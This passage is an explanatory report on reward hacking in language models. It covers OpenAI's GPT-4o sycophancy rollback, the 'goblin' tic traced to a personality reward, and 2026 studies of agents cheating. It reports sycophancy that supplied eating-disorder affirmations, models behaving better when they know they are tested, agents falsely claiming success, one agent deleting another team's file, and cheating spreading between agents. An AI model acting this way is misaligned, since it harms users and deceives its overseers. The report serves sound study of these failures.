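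Changes that each look safe can cause a failure when combined. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while the newer signals score the honest answer 0.6 and the flattering one 1.0. With all the weight on the primary signal, the honest answer leads by 0.3. Moving 15% of the weight to the newer signals cuts that lead to 0.195. After three such changes, the newer signals have 45% of the weight and the flattering answer leads by 0.015. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

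OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, attributes the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so averaging several signals based on their ratings or bounding the scores would not have removed the incentive to flatter them.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran test sets, safety tests, hands-on expert testing and a trial with a small number of users. Results on the test sets generally looked good, and the people in the trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers worried about a change in tone and style, and some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these doubts against the trial results and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

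The trial was a poor independent check on the update because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the update had added to the reward. If flattery earned good ratings in the training data, it would probably earn them in the trial too. The experts' doubts were more useful evidence because the new reward signal was not based on the experts' judgements.

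Sycophancy was already a known exploit. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists research from October 2023 suggesting that human feedback contributes to it. Laboratories can measure sycophancy, but OpenAI's release process didn't include a test for it, so the exploit reached users.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and completed it the next day. It monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday the problem was clear. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger. ChatGPT supplied them. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous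 version, which took about 24 hours.

Neither the new prompt nor the rollback repaired the reward, and the rollback also discarded anything the update had improved. OpenAI promised changes to training, including giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That may be a better proxy than an immediate rating, but it is still a proxy, and it takes longer to measure.

Most of the changes OpenAI described in detail concern how it decides whether to release a model. The company said it would add sycophancy tests, block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an early test phase for volunteers. These checks can keep a flattering model from reaching most users, but they do not stop training from producing one. OpenAI did not say in either account how many people took part in the trial, or whether later training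 still used the signal from thumbs ratings.

### The goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include both words in the check. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, increases that did not seem especially alarming at the time.

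Such a change causes very little measurable drift from the starting model. If the share of answers containing "goblin" rose from 1 in 1,000 to 2.75 in 1,000 and nothing else changed, the KL divergence would be about 0.001. A single "goblin" in an answer is also harmless, like a single "Okay" at the start of a counselling reply in Baldo and colleagues' experiment.

The increase was larger with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI found that most of the mentions came from users who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional personality with instructions to be playful and passionate about knowledge. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

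OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses that the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses containing either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This is good evidence that the incentive came from this reward, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the words, because those responses may have been more playful in other ways too. Adding a goblin to otherwise identical responses, much as Fein and colleagues did with hedges, would show whether the word alone raises the score.

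The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins without those instructions grew by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI thinks such a habit can spread further when developers use the model's rewarded responses, some of which contain goblins, as examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

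Because of this loop, if a developer fine-tunes a model on text that often mentions goblins and then uses it as the reference model, a KL penalty could discourage the policy from dropping the habit of mentioning them.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also made two narrow changes to training to address the known bias, removing the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtering training data that contained the creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more than GPT-5.4 did.

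OpenAI resorted to patching GPT-5.5 in Codex with an instruction never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. According to PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*, Wired had drawn attention to the instruction before OpenAI explained it.

OpenAI's response was adaptive because the company changed training after seeing what its models did. But it made the correction between generations of models, and it retired the personality about four months after the first measurements. The investigation also produced new tools for tracing such habits to their source. OpenAI did not disclose how often goblins appeared in absolute terms. It also did not disclose how it had built the Nerdy reward, so it is unclear whether the high scores for goblins came from human raters or from a language model grading for playfulness.

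### Cheating rates in late 2026

The reward in the flattery incident was based on what people liked, whereas much of the evidence from late 2026 concerns automatic checks, such as tests that a program must pass. NIST, the US standards institute, explains that developers began to encounter reward hacking as they used reinforcement learning for complex tasks such as software development. Developers can often close a loophole in a test by rewriting the test, but they cannot change people's liking for flattery. Low cheating rates on automatically checked tasks are therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped flattering its users.

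In early December 2026, news outlets reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, where the AI safety firm Gray Swan publishes its test results. Its reward-hacking benchmark measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Gray Swan tests sycophancy separately.

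Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, compared with 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

The confidence intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the order of the leading models is uncertain. The fall between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 suggests that Anthropic improved its defences. But Gray Swan tests finished models, so its results cannot show which defence was responsible or whether it was static or adaptive.

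Some of the improvement may also come from models behaving better when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, which the model took in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line only lowered the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 from 57% to 53%. On a wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although the two had tied in Gray Swan's tests. peralice describes the work as very tentative.

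Cheating rates also vary with the task. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes Anthropic's attempt to correct a misaligned model with RLHF. Afterwards the model seemed well behaved in conversation but remained misaligned when programming, where work can be checked automatically. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have thought the correction had worked.

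Anthropic also tried "inoculation prompts", which tell the model during training that reward hacking is allowed. In one experiment summarised by Anthropic, researchers trained a model on examples of gaming tests, using prompts that asked it to game them, and the model did not learn to hack. The defence is static, but it doesn't require a list of exploits because the permission to cheat is general. It is meant to stop the habit from carrying over into ordinary use, and it doesn't detect cheating or make the training task harder to cheat on. MediaPost's *Anthropic Teaches 'Cheating' AI Models How To Behave* covered Anthropic's work on models that cheat in training in October 2026.

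Studying records of real work avoids the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. One agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it had failed to convert.

When agents share their work, catching one agent's cheat may not be enough to stop others from cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on six frontier models, with more than 20,000 agents. When the instructions promised to accept any work that passed the visible tests, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's submissions. Cheating rose to 94% among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

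Rejecting a cheat did not always stop agents from cheating. When Vaid changed only the label on a cheat from "accepted" to "rejected", most agents still copied it, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. Clearing the shared record did not remove the influence of an accepted cheat either. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record.
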